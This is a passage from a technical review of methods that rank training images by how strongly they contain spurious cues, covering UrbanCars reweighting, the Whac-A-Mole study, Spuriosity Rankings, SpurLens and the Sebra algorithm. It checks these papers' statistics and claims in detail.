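Ties also affect how well a ranking appears to perform. Kappiyath and colleagues' reference ranking for UrbanCars has only four tiers, which contain 7,220, 380, 380 and 20 training images, so about 82% of image pairs are tied. They measure agreement with *Kendall's tau*, which ranges from −1 to 1 and compares how many pairs two rankings put in the same order with how many they put in opposite orders. They use tau-b, a version that adjusts for ties, but separating images that the reference ranking ties still lowers the score. On the full training set, a ranking without ties can score at most about 0.43, even if it puts all four tiers in the right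 order.

Kappiyath and colleagues report 0.40 for the ranking method of Wang and colleagues and 0.85 for Sebra. Sebra could score 0.85 only if its ranking also had many ties or the comparison used a different mix of images. If the ranking from Wang and colleagues' method had no ties and the comparison covered the whole training set, its 0.40 was close to the maximum. Some of the difference between the two methods may therefore come from how they handle ties. Neither number measures how well a ranking orders the thousands of images within the largest tier.

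## The argument that an ordering beats a split

Kappiyath and colleagues have the same complaint about two-way splits and about groups: both treat all the images in a set alike, even though some contain more of the cue than others. They therefore prefer a ranking. Spelled out, the argument for a ranking has four premises:

1. Images in the same half of a split differ in how much of the cue they contain.
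2. Datasets contain several cues at once.
3. A method can estimate the finer order well enough.
4. The second step, which changes the training, makes use of that order.

Part of the argument holds for any dataset, because a correct ranking contains at least as much information as any split made by cutting it in two. Researchers can check, without debiasing a model, how much the images differ and how many cues they contain. In UrbanCars, the dataset's design determines the number of cues and their combinations. Reading the algorithm shows whether its second step uses the order, but only experiments can show whether a method recovers the order and whether the classifier improves as a result.

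### Evidence about the data

*Spuriosity Rankings* found that accuracy differed between the two ends of its rankings, which suggests that the cue affects classifiers. But the same difference would appear if every image either had the cue in full or lacked it. To show that variation within one half of a split matters, researchers would have to compare images from that half, such as otters with a lot of water and otters with a little.

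There is better evidence that datasets contain several cues. Li and colleagues found that an ordinary ImageNet classifier relies on watermarks, textures and backgrounds at once. Even datasets built around known cues can contain others. Kappiyath and colleagues looked through their rankings and found that car colour correlates with the class in UrbanCars, and bird colour with the class "landbird" in a bird dataset. It is debatable whether a bird's colour is spurious, since it is a feature of the bird itself.

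The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing a known cue can lead a model to exploit an unknown one, and tests for the known cue would not reveal this. How several cues act together is less clear. *MiMu* (2025) suggests that adding a weak cue may make a model rely less on a strong one, but leaves the question to future work.

### Three ways to reweight UrbanCars

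In UrbanCars, a second cue can make a split fail. Each class has 4,000 training images. The two cues, background and object, are independent, and each agrees with the class 95% of the time. So 0.95 × 0.95 × 4,000 = 3,610 urban cars have both usual cues, 190 have only the usual background, 190 have only the usual object and 10 have neither.

Suppose a first model relies on the background alone and flags the 200 urban cars on country backgrounds. Counting each of them 19 times gives them a total weight of 3,800, the same as the 3,800 urban cars on city backgrounds. If the country cars are reweighted the same way, the background no longer predicts the class. But urban cars with an urban object now have a weight of 3,610 + 19 × 190 = 7,220 out of 7,600, which is still 95%, so the object predicts the class as well as before.

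The table compares this reweighting with two others. The percentages are shares of the total weight in each class.

| Background | Object | Images | Unusual background × 19 | Any unusual cue × 361 | One unusual cue × 19, two × 361 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Usual | 3,610 | 47.5% | 2.5% | 25% |
| Usual | Unusual | 190 | 2.5% | 47.5% | 25% |
| Unusual | Usual | 190 | 47.5% | 47.5% | 25% |
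| Unusual | Unusual | 10 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 25% |

Multiplying the weight of every image with at least one unusual cue by 361 is also a two-way split, but it leaves no combination of background and object that predicts the class. A city street with a fire hydrant, the most common setting for urban cars and the rarest for country cars, now has 2.5% of the weight in each class. A city street with a cow has 47.5% in each. The three tiers in the last column also neutralize both cues.

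Splitting by background therefore fails because of where it divides the images, not because it produces only two sets. The extra tier does give images with both usual cues a quarter of the weight instead of 2.5%, so training makes more use of them. But it also gives a quarter to the ten rarest images in each class, which makes the result depend heavily on those ten.

### Mitigating one cue can amplify another

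The calculation helps explain the main finding of Li and colleagues, who named their study after Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which another mole pops up whenever the player hits one. They trained a ResNet-50 on UrbanCars with ERM and with various debiasing methods, running each experiment six times. They measured how far accuracy fell below the average when the background, the object or both were unusual.

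Some of these methods need labels for the spurious cues. Li and colleagues gave them labels for both cues or for only one, since real datasets rarely have labels for every cue. Besides discarding images to equalize the labelled groups (*subsampling*), they tested *domain-independent training*, which uses a shared network with a separate output layer for each value or combination of values of the labelled cues. The reported gaps imply these accuracies:

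| Method | Cue labels | Both usual | Only background unusual | Only object unusual | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 99.2% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Subsampling | Background | 94.5% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Subsampling | Object | 96.3% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| Domain-independent | Background | 96.1% | 96.9% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
| Domain-independent | Object | 96.1% | 58.1% | 97.0% | 58.4% |
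| Domain-independent | Both | 89.2% | 86.8% | 88.0% | 89.4% |

Subsampling by background keeps 200 images for each combination of class and background. The object still agrees with the class in about 95% of them, as in the calculation above. The resulting classifier's accuracy barely depended on the background but was about 38 points lower when the object was unusual. Subsampling by object had the opposite effect, and accuracy on unusual backgrounds fell well below the 50% expected from guessing. All four methods that Li and colleagues tested with labels for one cue widened the gap for the other by factors of 1.2 to 3.9.

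A wider gap does not have to mean that the classifier gives the other cue more weight. Alavi offers a different explanation, "loss of accidental support". In the simplified linear model described earlier, a cue that agrees with the class 95% of the time has a salience of log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Suppose an urban car stands on a city street next to a cow. With ordinary training, the background and the object cancel each other out:

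core + 2.94 − 2.94 = core.

The classifier is right as long as the core feature has any positive salience. Once training neutralizes the background, the total becomes

core − 2.94.

The object is as salient as before, but the background no longer offsets it. The classifier now misclassifies the image unless the core feature alone would predict the class more than 95% of the time. For an urban car with neither usual cue, the total rises from core − 5.89 to core − 2.94. The worst group can therefore improve while another group gets worse, as happened when Li and colleagues subsampled by background.

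Alavi also tested this on photographs, using a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second cue. Randomizing the backgrounds in training lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomizing the watermark as well raised worst-group accuracy further, to 98.2%. Alavi then added four artificial cues to pictures of cats and dogs. Of the significant drops in accuracy, 95% occurred in groups where the newly neutralized cue had pointed to the correct class.

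According to the same theory, a method doesn't have to neutralize every cue, as long as the core feature outweighs all the remaining cues combined. A second cue is therefore a problem for a split only if it is strong enough to matter once the first is neutralized.

### Methods that infer the cue

Methods without cue labels had the same difficulty, because ERM learned the two cues at different times. After one epoch, the ERM model's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice, which upweights the first model's errors, gave very different results depending on when that model stopped:

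| Method | Drop with unusual background | Drop with unusual object |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Just Train Twice, 1 epoch | 8.1 points | 13.3 points |
| Just Train Twice, 2 epochs | 23.3 points | 5.3 points |

In these runs, each image in the error set counted 100 times. If that set had contained exactly the images with at least one unusual cue, each cue would have agreed with the class in only 53% of the reweighted data. The first model did not produce that set at either stopping time. Li and colleagues also added a second biased network to Learning from Failure, hoping that each network would learn a different cue. All three gaps were slightly larger than with ERM.

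The problem also appears on ImageNet. Training on images with altered textures made the classifier less dependent on texture but more dependent on watermarks. Adding a watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 points for a classifier trained with ERM. Pretraining on far more data hasn't solved the problem. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested debiasing methods on UrbanCars using fixed features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. Most of the methods had lower worst-group accuracy than a plain linear classifier on the same features.

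Li and colleagues propose *Last Layer Ensemble*, which trains a separate final layer for each type of cue, using images in which that cue has been altered, and another layer that estimates which type of alteration a new image resembles. It reduced the drops on UrbanCars to 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both. The method requires knowing which types of cue exist, but not which images contain them. The study is strong evidence that debiasing should account for several cues, but not that a ranking is the best way to do so, because *Last Layer Ensemble* does not order the images.

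### Rankings, splits and groupings

Any threshold turns a ranking into a split. A ranking of 4,000 images without ties contains 3,999 possible splits, and a researcher can choose among them later or use several. A correct ranking holds at least as much information as any one of these splits, since it determines all of them and can't be recovered from any single one. This doesn't apply to a split from another source, and a poor ranking can easily be less useful than a split by a model that identified the cue correctly.

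A single ranking cannot produce every grouping by threshold, however. Suppose urban cars with both usual cues rank first, followed by those with only the usual background, those with only the usual object, and finally those with neither. A threshold in the middle separates city backgrounds from country backgrounds, but no threshold separates urban objects from country objects, because the cars with urban objects rank first and third. Swapping the two middle sets would allow the object split but not the background split.

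In any ranking, lowering the threshold can only add images to the set above it, so of any two sets formed this way, one contains the other. The set of cars with city backgrounds and the set of cars with urban objects overlap, but neither contains the other.

An ordering can only rank images as higher or lower, so it cannot express the difference in kind between images that lack only the background cue and images that lack only the object cue. This does not harm the three-tier reweighting in UrbanCars, because both cues are equally reliable there. If the object agreed with the class only 90% of the time, 380 urban cars would have only an unusual object and 180 would have only an unusual background. If both kinds of image then got the same weight, images with a city street and a country object would be more than twice as common among urban cars as among country cars. The cues would still predict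 the class, and a method would need to tell the two kinds apart to prevent this.

If the ranking puts the stronger cue first, it separates the different kinds of sample. But the method must also identify where one kind ends and the next begins, which gets harder as the number of cues grows. Five cues that are each present or absent form 32 combinations, but counting how many are present gives only six levels.

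### Whether the added detail is noise

A two-way split has to put each image on the correct side, while a full ranking of 4,000 images has to order about eight million pairs correctly. One objection to ranking is that much of this extra detail could be noise.

There is some evidence for this argument. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (2024) found that difficulty scores for training examples vary a lot between runs, and much more for some examples than for others. However, 85% of the variation in scores among examples lay along a single direction shared by the scoring methods, so the scores were far from random.

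Other measures are more stable. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) uses prediction depth, roughly the layer at which a network's prediction for an image settles. This depth was highly consistent across random starts and similar architectures. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that language models learned 300 examples in a consistent order over ten runs with different training data.

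Noise also affects a split, since small errors can move samples near the threshold to the other side. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) sorted training problems for language models by difficulty, based on 32 sampled answers to each problem. Measuring the same model twice gave two sets whose overlap was 80% of their combined size. For separately trained models the overlap was 75%, so most of the apparent disagreement between models came from measurement noise. With 128 answers per problem, the overlap for the same model rose to 88%.

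All four works measure difficulty rather than spuriosity, so they can't show that a ranking by spuriosity is accurate. A ranking could be perfectly repeatable because it reflects how hard the car itself is to recognize. Overall agreement between two rankings can also be misleading, because Kendall's tau will be about 0.5 even if they agree only on which images belong in each of two equal halves and order the images within each half at random.

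The same problem affects comparisons with a coarse reference. In UrbanCars, a split that correctly separates images with both usual cues from all the others would score 0.99 against the four-tier ranking that Kappiyath and colleagues use as a reference, higher than the 0.85 they report for Sebra. If the comparison used equal numbers of images with each combination of cues, this split would score 0.71 and a correct split by background would score 0.82. A score of 0.85 is therefore weak evidence that a ranking captures more than a good split would.

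A better test would use only images from the same half. Researchers could rank them several times from different random starts and check whether the order stays the same. They would also need to compare the order with the actual amount of the cue. UrbanCars is convenient for this because its images are composites. Researchers could create a known order by pasting the same car onto backgrounds that show more or less of a city.

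### Whether the training uses the order

Even an accurate ordering helps only if the second step uses it. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, retraining a classifier on images from the low-spuriosity end reduced the spurious gap to below 5%, with little loss in overall accuracy. But a two-way split that selected the same images would have worked just as well.

Sebra uses more of the order in its contrastive step, which compares images within the same class. The step pushes each image's representation away from those of images with the same rank and pulls it towards those of images with lower spuriosity. Kappiyath and colleagues reason that images of the same rank probably share spurious cues, while images further down the ranking are less likely to.

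If the ranks matched the four UrbanCars combinations, however, the order would make little difference to most images. An urban car with both usual cues would move away from the other 3,609 like it and towards the remaining 390, just as it would under a two-way split. This applies to about 90% of each class. Of those 390 images, 380 still share either the background or the object type with it, so a lower rank does not guarantee that both cues differ.

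The order matters mainly for the 380 images with exactly one usual cue. The ranking gives them images with lower spuriosity to move towards, which a two-way split would not. For instance, it can pair an urban car on a city street next to a cow with one on a forest road next to a fire hydrant, which shares neither cue. Such pairs could help the network to ignore both cues. Sebra's actual ranks are training epochs and may divide the images more finely, so more images could be affected.

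Researchers could test whether this extra information helps by randomly shuffling the order within each half of the split while keeping the first model, the second step and all settings the same. If accuracy fell, the finer order would have helped beyond the split alone. If accuracy stayed the same, either the order within each half was noise or the training did not make use of it.

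## Rankings that rely on people or pretrained models

To train on an order of images, or to test whether it helps, researchers first need a way to produce one. Three methods do this with help from people or pretrained models:

| Method | Source of the cues | What it sorts by |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | People judge the features of a trained network | Activation of the spurious features |
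| Azizmalayeri and colleagues | None, since the method names no cues | How poorly a detector finds the labelled object |
| Hosseini and colleagues | A language model proposes them | How confidently a detector finds the cue |

### From a network's features to a ranking

Wang and colleagues built on a procedure that Singla and Feizi (2021) introduced in *Salient ImageNet*. The full method has five steps:

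1. Train an image network adversarially, so that small changes to an image barely affect it.
2. For each class, select the five neural features that contribute most to the network's score for that class.
3. Show five crowdworkers what each feature responds to, and ask them whether this is the main object, a separate object or the background.
4. Label the feature core if most of them choose the main object, and spurious otherwise.
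5. Run every image of the class through the network once, and sort the images by the average standardized activation of the spurious features.

The network is a ResNet-50 with 2,048 neural features. Its score for a class is a weighted sum of their activations, so the average contribution of feature j to class c is

importance(j, c) = (mean activation of j) × (weight of j in the score for c).

The mean covers the training images that the network assigns to class c. An earlier method looked instead for features associated with the network's errors. Singla and Feizi point out that this misses a cue that leads the network to correct predictions. If every otter in a dataset is in the water, a network that relies on water makes no errors that could reveal this reliance.

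In step 3, the crowdworkers see the five images that activate the feature most, each with two visualizations. A *heatmap* marks the region that activates the feature. This region can contain more than one thing, such as a cougar and some wires in one of Singla and Feizi's examples. A *feature attack* changes the pixels to increase the activation, which exaggerates whatever the feature responds to, in this example the wires.

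Singla and Feizi annotated 232 ImageNet classes, and Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) annotated the other 768 in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*. This completed the set of 5,000 class-feature pairs mentioned earlier, 630 of which are spurious. In 15 classes, all five features are spurious.

Some of these votes were close. For the Alpine ibex, a wild goat, one feature responds to mountains. Two workers thought it showed the main object and three did not, so the feature counts as spurious. One different vote would have removed it from the ranking. Classes with any spurious features have fewer than two on average, so a single vote can change the order of a whole class.

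The features come from an adversarially trained network, but the cues also affect standard networks. Singla and Feizi tested a standard ResNet-50 on drakes (male ducks), which it recognized 95.4% of the time without added noise. Adding noise to the region of any one spurious feature, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding it to a core feature, such as the head, lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points.

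### Why adversarial training makes features readable

In an ordinary network, changes too small for people to see can alter a feature's activation considerably. A feature attack on such a network often produces something that looks like noise, which tells a crowdworker little. Adversarial training reduces this sensitivity. Instead of the ordinary loss on each image x with label y, it minimizes

the maximum of loss(x + δ, y) over all changes δ with length at most ε.

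The network used here has ε = 3, measured as Euclidean distance over all pixel values. A change of this size, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, alters each value by less than 1% of its range. The network has to classify the image correctly even after the worst such change, so it cannot depend on patterns this small. A feature attack therefore has to change the image visibly, for example by adding wires, to raise a feature's activation substantially.

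*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) describes this as imposing a human prior on the features a network can learn. In its experiments, directly maximizing a feature produced recognizable images without the extra constraints that ordinary networks need.

Srinivas and Bordt (2023) offer an explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Some changes to a photograph produce another plausible photograph, while others, such as random speckle, do not. If a network is much less sensitive to the implausible changes, the direction that most affects its output must consist mainly of plausible changes. They also found that a network can be too robust, so a larger ε isn't always better.

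Singla and colleagues found that adversarially trained ResNets depended more on regions outside the object than ordinary ResNets did. Wang and colleagues accept this side effect because they use the network to find spurious cues rather than to classify images. They argue that any feature the network overlooks is more likely to be core than spurious.

### How reliable the labels are, and what they cost

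Crowdworkers label a feature after seeing five images, but the ranking applies the feature to every image in the class. A second study therefore checked whether the feature responds to the same thing in more images. It covered the 260 images with the highest activation, out of about 1,300 training images per ImageNet class. Workers compared heatmaps from 15 of these images, including the five with the lowest activation among the 260.

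Of the 5,000 pairs, 4,763 (95.3%) passed. Singla and colleagues also report that 96.5% of core features passed, but only 86.8% of spurious ones (547 of 630). The lower figure is the relevant one because only spurious features enter the ranking.

The study also covered only the top 20% of each class, which leaves out the low-spuriosity images that Wang and colleagues use to retrain classifiers. A low activation could mean that the cue is absent or that it looks unusual, like a frozen lake for a feature that responds to ripples. The evidence for the low end of the ranking consists mainly of example images, most of which do lack the cue.

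Wang and colleagues estimate that a person with a suitable interface needs no more than 30 to 40 seconds per class, or 8 to 11 hours for 1,000 classes. This assumes that one person spends six to eight seconds on each of five features. In their own study, five workers judged each feature, making 25 judgments per class. The workers earned $0.10 per judgment, or about $8 an hour, so each judgment took about 45 seconds and each class took almost 19 minutes of work. A single quick judgment would probably be less reliable, given votes as close as the one on the ibex.

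### A cheaper variant with fixed features

Adversarial training is slow and needs a lot of data. Wang and colleagues therefore tried keeping the ImageNet network's features fixed and training only a new final layer for each task, which takes minutes. The new layer's weights show which features matter for the new classes, and people then judge those features as before.

On Waterbirds, this found features that respond only to the background. On CelebA, where the known cue for hair colour is gender, it also found features that respond to faces. The images with the highest and lowest activations differed in skin colour, so a classifier might associate brown skin with brown hair. The approach also worked on UTKFace, a set of over 20,000 face photographs not designed to contain spurious cues. For gender, the features included suits and ties for men and the colour pink for women.

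The variant needs no adversarial training on the new dataset, but it can find only cues that the ImageNet features already represent. Those features probably represent water, trees and clothing, but are less likely to represent a hospital's marker on an X-ray. Wang and colleagues also inspected 15 features per class on UTKFace instead of five, which triples the human work. They judged the results by looking at images, although they could have used the group labels in Waterbirds to count how often the ranking put the two backgrounds in the right order.

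### The spurious gap in 89 models

A ranking lets researchers measure a classifier's bias without collecting new photographs. Wang and colleagues calculated the spurious gap of each class from ImageNet's validation images. Each class has 50, so each set of 10 images at either end of the ranking is a fifth of the class. If a classifier recognizes 9 of the 10 otter images with the most water and 6 of the 10 with the least, its gap for otters is 30 percentage points.

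On average over the 357 classes with known spurious features, all 89 models in their comparison were 10 to 30 points less accurate at the low-spuriosity end. The models included convolutional networks and transformers, trained with and without labels. The gap varied much more between individual classes and was negative for some.

The same classes tended to have large gaps in different models. The correlation between two models' class-wise gaps averaged 0.69. The main text of *Spuriosity Rankings* gives this number as Pearson's r, but one appendix calls it r². If it is r, one model's gaps explain about half of the variation in another's. The variance of the gaps was also 3.1 times as large across classes as across models.

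Wang and colleagues conclude that bias depends much more on the training data than on how a model learns from them. This would also justify using one network to find cues for all the others. But their measurements probably exaggerate the role of the data. Every model was given the same 20 images of each class, so a few blurry or mislabelled ones would affect all the models' gaps and raise the correlation. A class's gap also depends on only 20 images, whereas a model's average gap depends on 7,140, so chance alone makes gaps vary more between classes than between models.

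In another experiment that supports the conclusion, Wang and colleagues greyed out, blurred or scrambled the region of each feature in all 5,000 pairs and measured the change in accuracy for a ResNet-50 and a small transformer. The changes correlated at 0.72 between the two networks, so both relied on similar details of the same features.

The accuracy gap between high- and low-spuriosity images doesn't always agree with other measures of bias. CLIP, which was pretrained on images and captions, classified ImageNet photographs without further training and did better on low-spuriosity images than its accuracy on high-spuriosity ones would predict. Adversarially trained networks did worse than predicted. (The introduction to *Spuriosity Rankings* reverses these two results.) Singla and colleagues compared how much accuracy fell when they added noise to the object with how much it fell when they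 added noise to the rest of the image. Of the 42 models they tested, the transformer versions of CLIP relied least on the object.

Wang and colleagues object that noisy images are unnatural and that models differ in how well they tolerate noise, although Singla and colleagues' score adjusts for overall tolerance. The gap is limited to cues that a network learned from ImageNet, whereas CLIP learned from other data and may rely on other cues. CLIP's class-wise gaps also had the lowest correlation with those of other models. A small gap therefore doesn't show that CLIP relies less on spurious cues in general.

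### Sorting by how well a detector finds the object

Wang and colleagues suggest two ways to replace the crowdworkers. Software could outline the object and flag a feature as spurious if its heatmap lies mostly outside the outline, or a model such as CLIP could compare each image with a written description of a cue. Azizmalayeri and colleagues rank images without cues, using only OWL-ViT's confidence that the labelled object is present. Their method provides a ranking for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, including the 643 for which crowdworkers found no spurious feature.

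To test it, they retrained from scratch the last layer of two pretrained networks, a ResNet-50 and a small transformer, on 100 images per class. They compared four ways of choosing these images: from the low-spuriosity end, from the middle, from the high-spuriosity end, or at random.

The results for the two ends of the ranking are hard to interpret because the paper uses "top" and "bottom" inconsistently. It defines "top" as the images with the highest spuriosity. By this definition, training on low-spuriosity images made accuracy steadier across the ranking, as Wang and colleagues also found. But in a later test, which added noise to the object or the background, models trained on "top" images were more robust than those trained on "bottom" images, and the paper presents this as a success for the method. This makes sense only if "top" now means the images where the detector was most confident,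 which have the lowest spuriosity. The appendix also seems to use this second meaning, which would reverse the result about steadier accuracy.

The results for the middle and random subsets don't depend on these labels, and they are less favourable to the ranking. With the ResNet and weak noise, both subsets gave more robust models than either end of the ranking did. They also gave the best overall performance on ordinary ImageNet images and on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that are hard to classify, although the "bottom" subset did well on ImageNet-A alone. Azizmalayeri and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of image styles in the middle and random subsets. A subset in which the object is always easy or always hard to see leaves out many of the kinds of images a classifier will encounter.

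The noise test also depended on the detector, because it treated whatever was inside OWL-ViT's rectangle as the object. When the detector marked the wrong region, the ranking and the test had the same error.

### Asking a language model for cues

SpurLens, by Hosseini and colleagues, measures bias in multimodal language models but does not retrain them. GPT-4 lists 32 candidate cues for each object, and further prompts to it filter out unsuitable ones, such as parts of the object or things with no clear outline. OWLv2, a successor to OWL-ViT, then ranks the images by each remaining cue. The multimodal model answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about whether the object is present in each of the 50 or 100 images at each end of each ranking, and SpurLens uses these answers to measure the spurious gaps.

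Llama-3.2, for example, recognized 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse.

People agreed with the detector on about nine out of ten images overall, but they found the cue in only 84% of the ImageNet images at the high-spuriosity end. For 20 object-cue pairs, Hosseini and colleagues also recalculated the gaps using human labels instead of the detector's results. The two sets of gaps correlated at 0.988, so the detector's errors hardly affected the measurement.

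A bigger problem is that SpurLens reports only the candidate with the largest gap. Even if none of the candidates mattered, some would have a positive gap by chance, and SpurLens would select the largest. Hosseini and colleagues estimated this effect by generating 16 random rankings per object and keeping the one with the largest gap. The table shows their results, in percentage points, on two datasets. COCO contains everyday scenes with 80 types of object. Hard ImageNet consists of 15 ImageNet classes that Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) selected for their very strong spurious cues. A ranking based on neural features and human judgment already existed for these classes.

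| Model | Hard ImageNet, SpurLens | Hard ImageNet, neural features | Hard ImageNet, best of 16 random | COCO, SpurLens | COCO, best of 16 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 15.2 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.2 | 15.0 | 12.1 | 8.5 | 14.8 | 8.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 13.2 | 7.5 | 7.4 | 16.0 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.6 | 6.3 | 9.1 | 20.4 | 10.6 |

On COCO, the gaps were clearly larger than chance would produce, but the selection could account for roughly half of each. On Hard ImageNet, Qwen2-VL's gap was barely above the random result. A newer model, Qwen3.5, had gaps of 9.7 points on Hard ImageNet and 10.5 on COCO, but there was no random comparison for these.

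Hosseini and colleagues consider SpurLens more effective than the older ranking because it found larger gaps. But they used only one older ranking per class, while for SpurLens they kept the best of up to 32. For GPT-4o-mini, even the best random ranking had a larger gap than the neural features. It would be fairer to choose the cue on one half of the images and measure the gap on the other.

SpurLens can also rank images that do not contain the object, to test whether the cue makes a model report it. On COCO, GPT-4o-mini wrongly reported the object in 11.2% of images at the high-spuriosity end and 1.4% at the low end. On 100 ImageNet classes, false reports were 18 to 26 times as common at the high end for the four models in the table. Qwen3.5 had rates of 18.8% and 1.9%, a factor of about 10. The revised paper still claims a factor of at least 18 for all models.

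Warning the models about the cue did not remove the bias. When Hosseini and colleagues named the strongest cue in the question, the recognition gap rose from 6.2 to 8.1 points for Qwen2-VL and from 6.2 to 6.9 for LLaVA, but fell from 10.4 to 9.6 for Llama.

### What each ranking misses

Crowdworkers can judge only the features they are shown. Singla and Feizi found more spurious features at ranks four and five than at higher ranks, which suggests that there are others below the cutoff. The 643 ImageNet classes with no known spurious cue may therefore still have one.

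SpurLens is limited to the cues that its language model lists. For Hard ImageNet, Hosseini and colleagues compared GPT-4's lists with those of two other language models. About half of the other models' suggestions were nearly identical to one of GPT-4's, and about a third were not closely related to any. Language models also propose cues without using the dataset. They are unlikely to suggest a Chinese watermark as a cue for cartons, because cartons don't usually appear with one, but Li and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers rely on this cue. A method that starts from a network trained on the dataset might find it.

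Wang and colleagues' method also assumes that a cue has its own neuron. Networks can store more features than they have neurons by representing each feature as a pattern across several neurons, which researchers call *superposition*. A cue stored this way might not appear in the top five, or its heatmaps might show a confusing mixture of features.

Adversarial training may help with this. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found that it reduced superposition in small artificial networks. According to *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), this happens because the network drops features that small changes can disrupt, which leaves fewer to store. But *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition, and that the effect depends on how complex the task is for a network of that size. Wang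 and colleagues note that the approach could also work without single neurons, by sorting images along any direction in the representation that corresponds to a cue.

Some cues have no location in the image. Singla and Feizi warn that heatmaps and feature attacks may not reveal attributes such as gender or race, although the skin colour features in CelebA show that they sometimes can. SpurLens excludes sunlight and other things without clear boundaries because the detector can't find them reliably, so it would miss a classifier's reliance on daylight to recognize cows. The ranking by Azizmalayeri and colleagues would also miss this cue, and could even order the images in reverse, because daylight makes a cow easier to detect and so lowers the image's spuriosity.

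The detector may also have learned spurious cues. If OWL-ViT is more confident about an otter when the image contains water, otters in water will get high detection scores and therefore low spuriosity. Retraining on these images would strengthen the cue the method is meant to remove. Azizmalayeri and colleagues did not test for this.

SpurLens is less prone to this problem because it looks for the cue and compares only images that all contain the object or all lack it. Its results still depend on the choice of detector. Hosseini and colleagues found that Grounding DINO often detected cues that weren't there and that YOLO-World missed many real ones. They chose OWLv2 after looking at examples, and for Hard ImageNet they also reviewed the detector's results by hand. They describe SpurLens as working without human supervision, but people helped decide which results to trust.

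## Rankings read from the order of learning

To build Sebra, short for Self-Guided Bias Ranking, Kappiyath and colleagues train a network on the labelled training set and record when it learns each image. They then rank the images in each class from high spuriosity to low in the order the network learned them. This ranking relies on an assumption they call *Hardness-Spuriosity Symmetry*, that images with fewer spurious cues are harder to learn. Sebra needs no crowdworkers, object detector or list of cues.

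Just Train Twice also relies on what a network learns first, but it has to stop training its first model at the right time. Sebra doesn't need one stopping time for all images, since it records the epoch in which the network learns each one.

### The algorithm

Sebra starts with the whole training set and repeats these steps for up to R epochs:

1. For every image still in training, compute p, the probability the network gives to the correct class.
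2. Give the image the weight u = p^(1/β), where β is a setting.
3. Train the network on the weighted loss.
4. Remove every image whose p is now above a threshold, and use the number of the current epoch as its rank.

A removed image never returns to training. Images still unranked at the end count as the least spurious. If several images are removed in the same epoch, those with a larger u count as more spurious. For UrbanCars, Kappiyath and colleagues used β = 1.25 and a threshold of 0.75.

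The method can fail when the classes have different sizes. Kappiyath and colleagues warn that the network may favour one class and make the remaining training set increasingly unbalanced. If most of the remaining images are camels, for example, a network can reach a high p on them by always predicting "camel", and their ranks then do not reflect spurious cues. Kappiyath and colleagues also acknowledge that Sebra is sensitive to wrong labels.

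### Why removing images brings out the next cue

Kappiyath and colleagues illustrate the idea with cows that mostly stand on grass in daylight and camels that mostly stand in the desert at night. The network learns the ground first because it is the easiest cue. Images of cows on grass and camels on sand then pass the threshold and leave the training set. The ground is misleading for the remaining images, but lighting still matches the class for most of them, so the network learns lighting next. Once the images where lighting matches the class have also left, the network can only identify the class from the animals themselves.

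In UrbanCars, the same steps would first remove the 3,800 urban cars on city backgrounds. Of the 200 urban cars that remain, 190 have an urban object beside them, so the object still matches the class in 95% of them.

The remaining urban cars all have country backgrounds, and the remaining country cars all have city backgrounds, so the background still predicts the class perfectly, but in reverse. The network could therefore learn the reversed rule instead of the object, a possibility the example leaves out. The ranking could still work, because a network that used both the reversed background and the object would be more confident about the 190 urban cars with an urban object than about the 10 without one, and would probably rank them first.

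It matters more that the network learns one cue at a time. If it used the background and the object together from the start, only the 3,610 urban cars with both usual cues would leave early. Of the other 390, 190 have the usual background and another 190 have the usual object, or 49% each. Neither cue would then predict the class, so the network would have no second cue to find.

Kappiyath and colleagues followed a network through training on UrbanCars, checking how often its answers matched the background, the object and the car on validation images in which the cues were unrelated to the class. The network learned the background first under both Sebra and ERM. Its reliance on the background then fell further under Sebra than under ERM, and its agreement with the object and with the car reached higher peaks, at different times. Under ERM, these two rose together. This is fairly direct evidence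 that removal separates the cues, at least on a dataset with two artificial ones.

### What the weights do

Even with removal, the network may start to fit the hardest images before it has finished learning the next cue, because under the ordinary loss the images it gets most wrong influence it most. Kappiyath and colleagues call this uneven influence "non-uniform gradient updates", and the weights counteract it.

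Suppose the cows on grass in daylight have left, and p for the other kinds of cow is as shown below. Under the ordinary loss, an image raises the network's score for the correct class with a strength of 1 − p. Sebra multiplies this strength by u, which is p^0.8 when β is 1.25.

| Cow | p | Push under the ordinary loss | Push under Sebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| On grass at night | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
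| On sand in daylight | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| On sand at night | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.09 |

The ordinary loss gives the cow on sand at night more than twice the influence of the cow on grass at night, while Sebra gives it a third of the influence of the cow on grass. With β = 1.25, Sebra gives images the most influence at p = 0.44, so training focuses on images that the network has partly learned.

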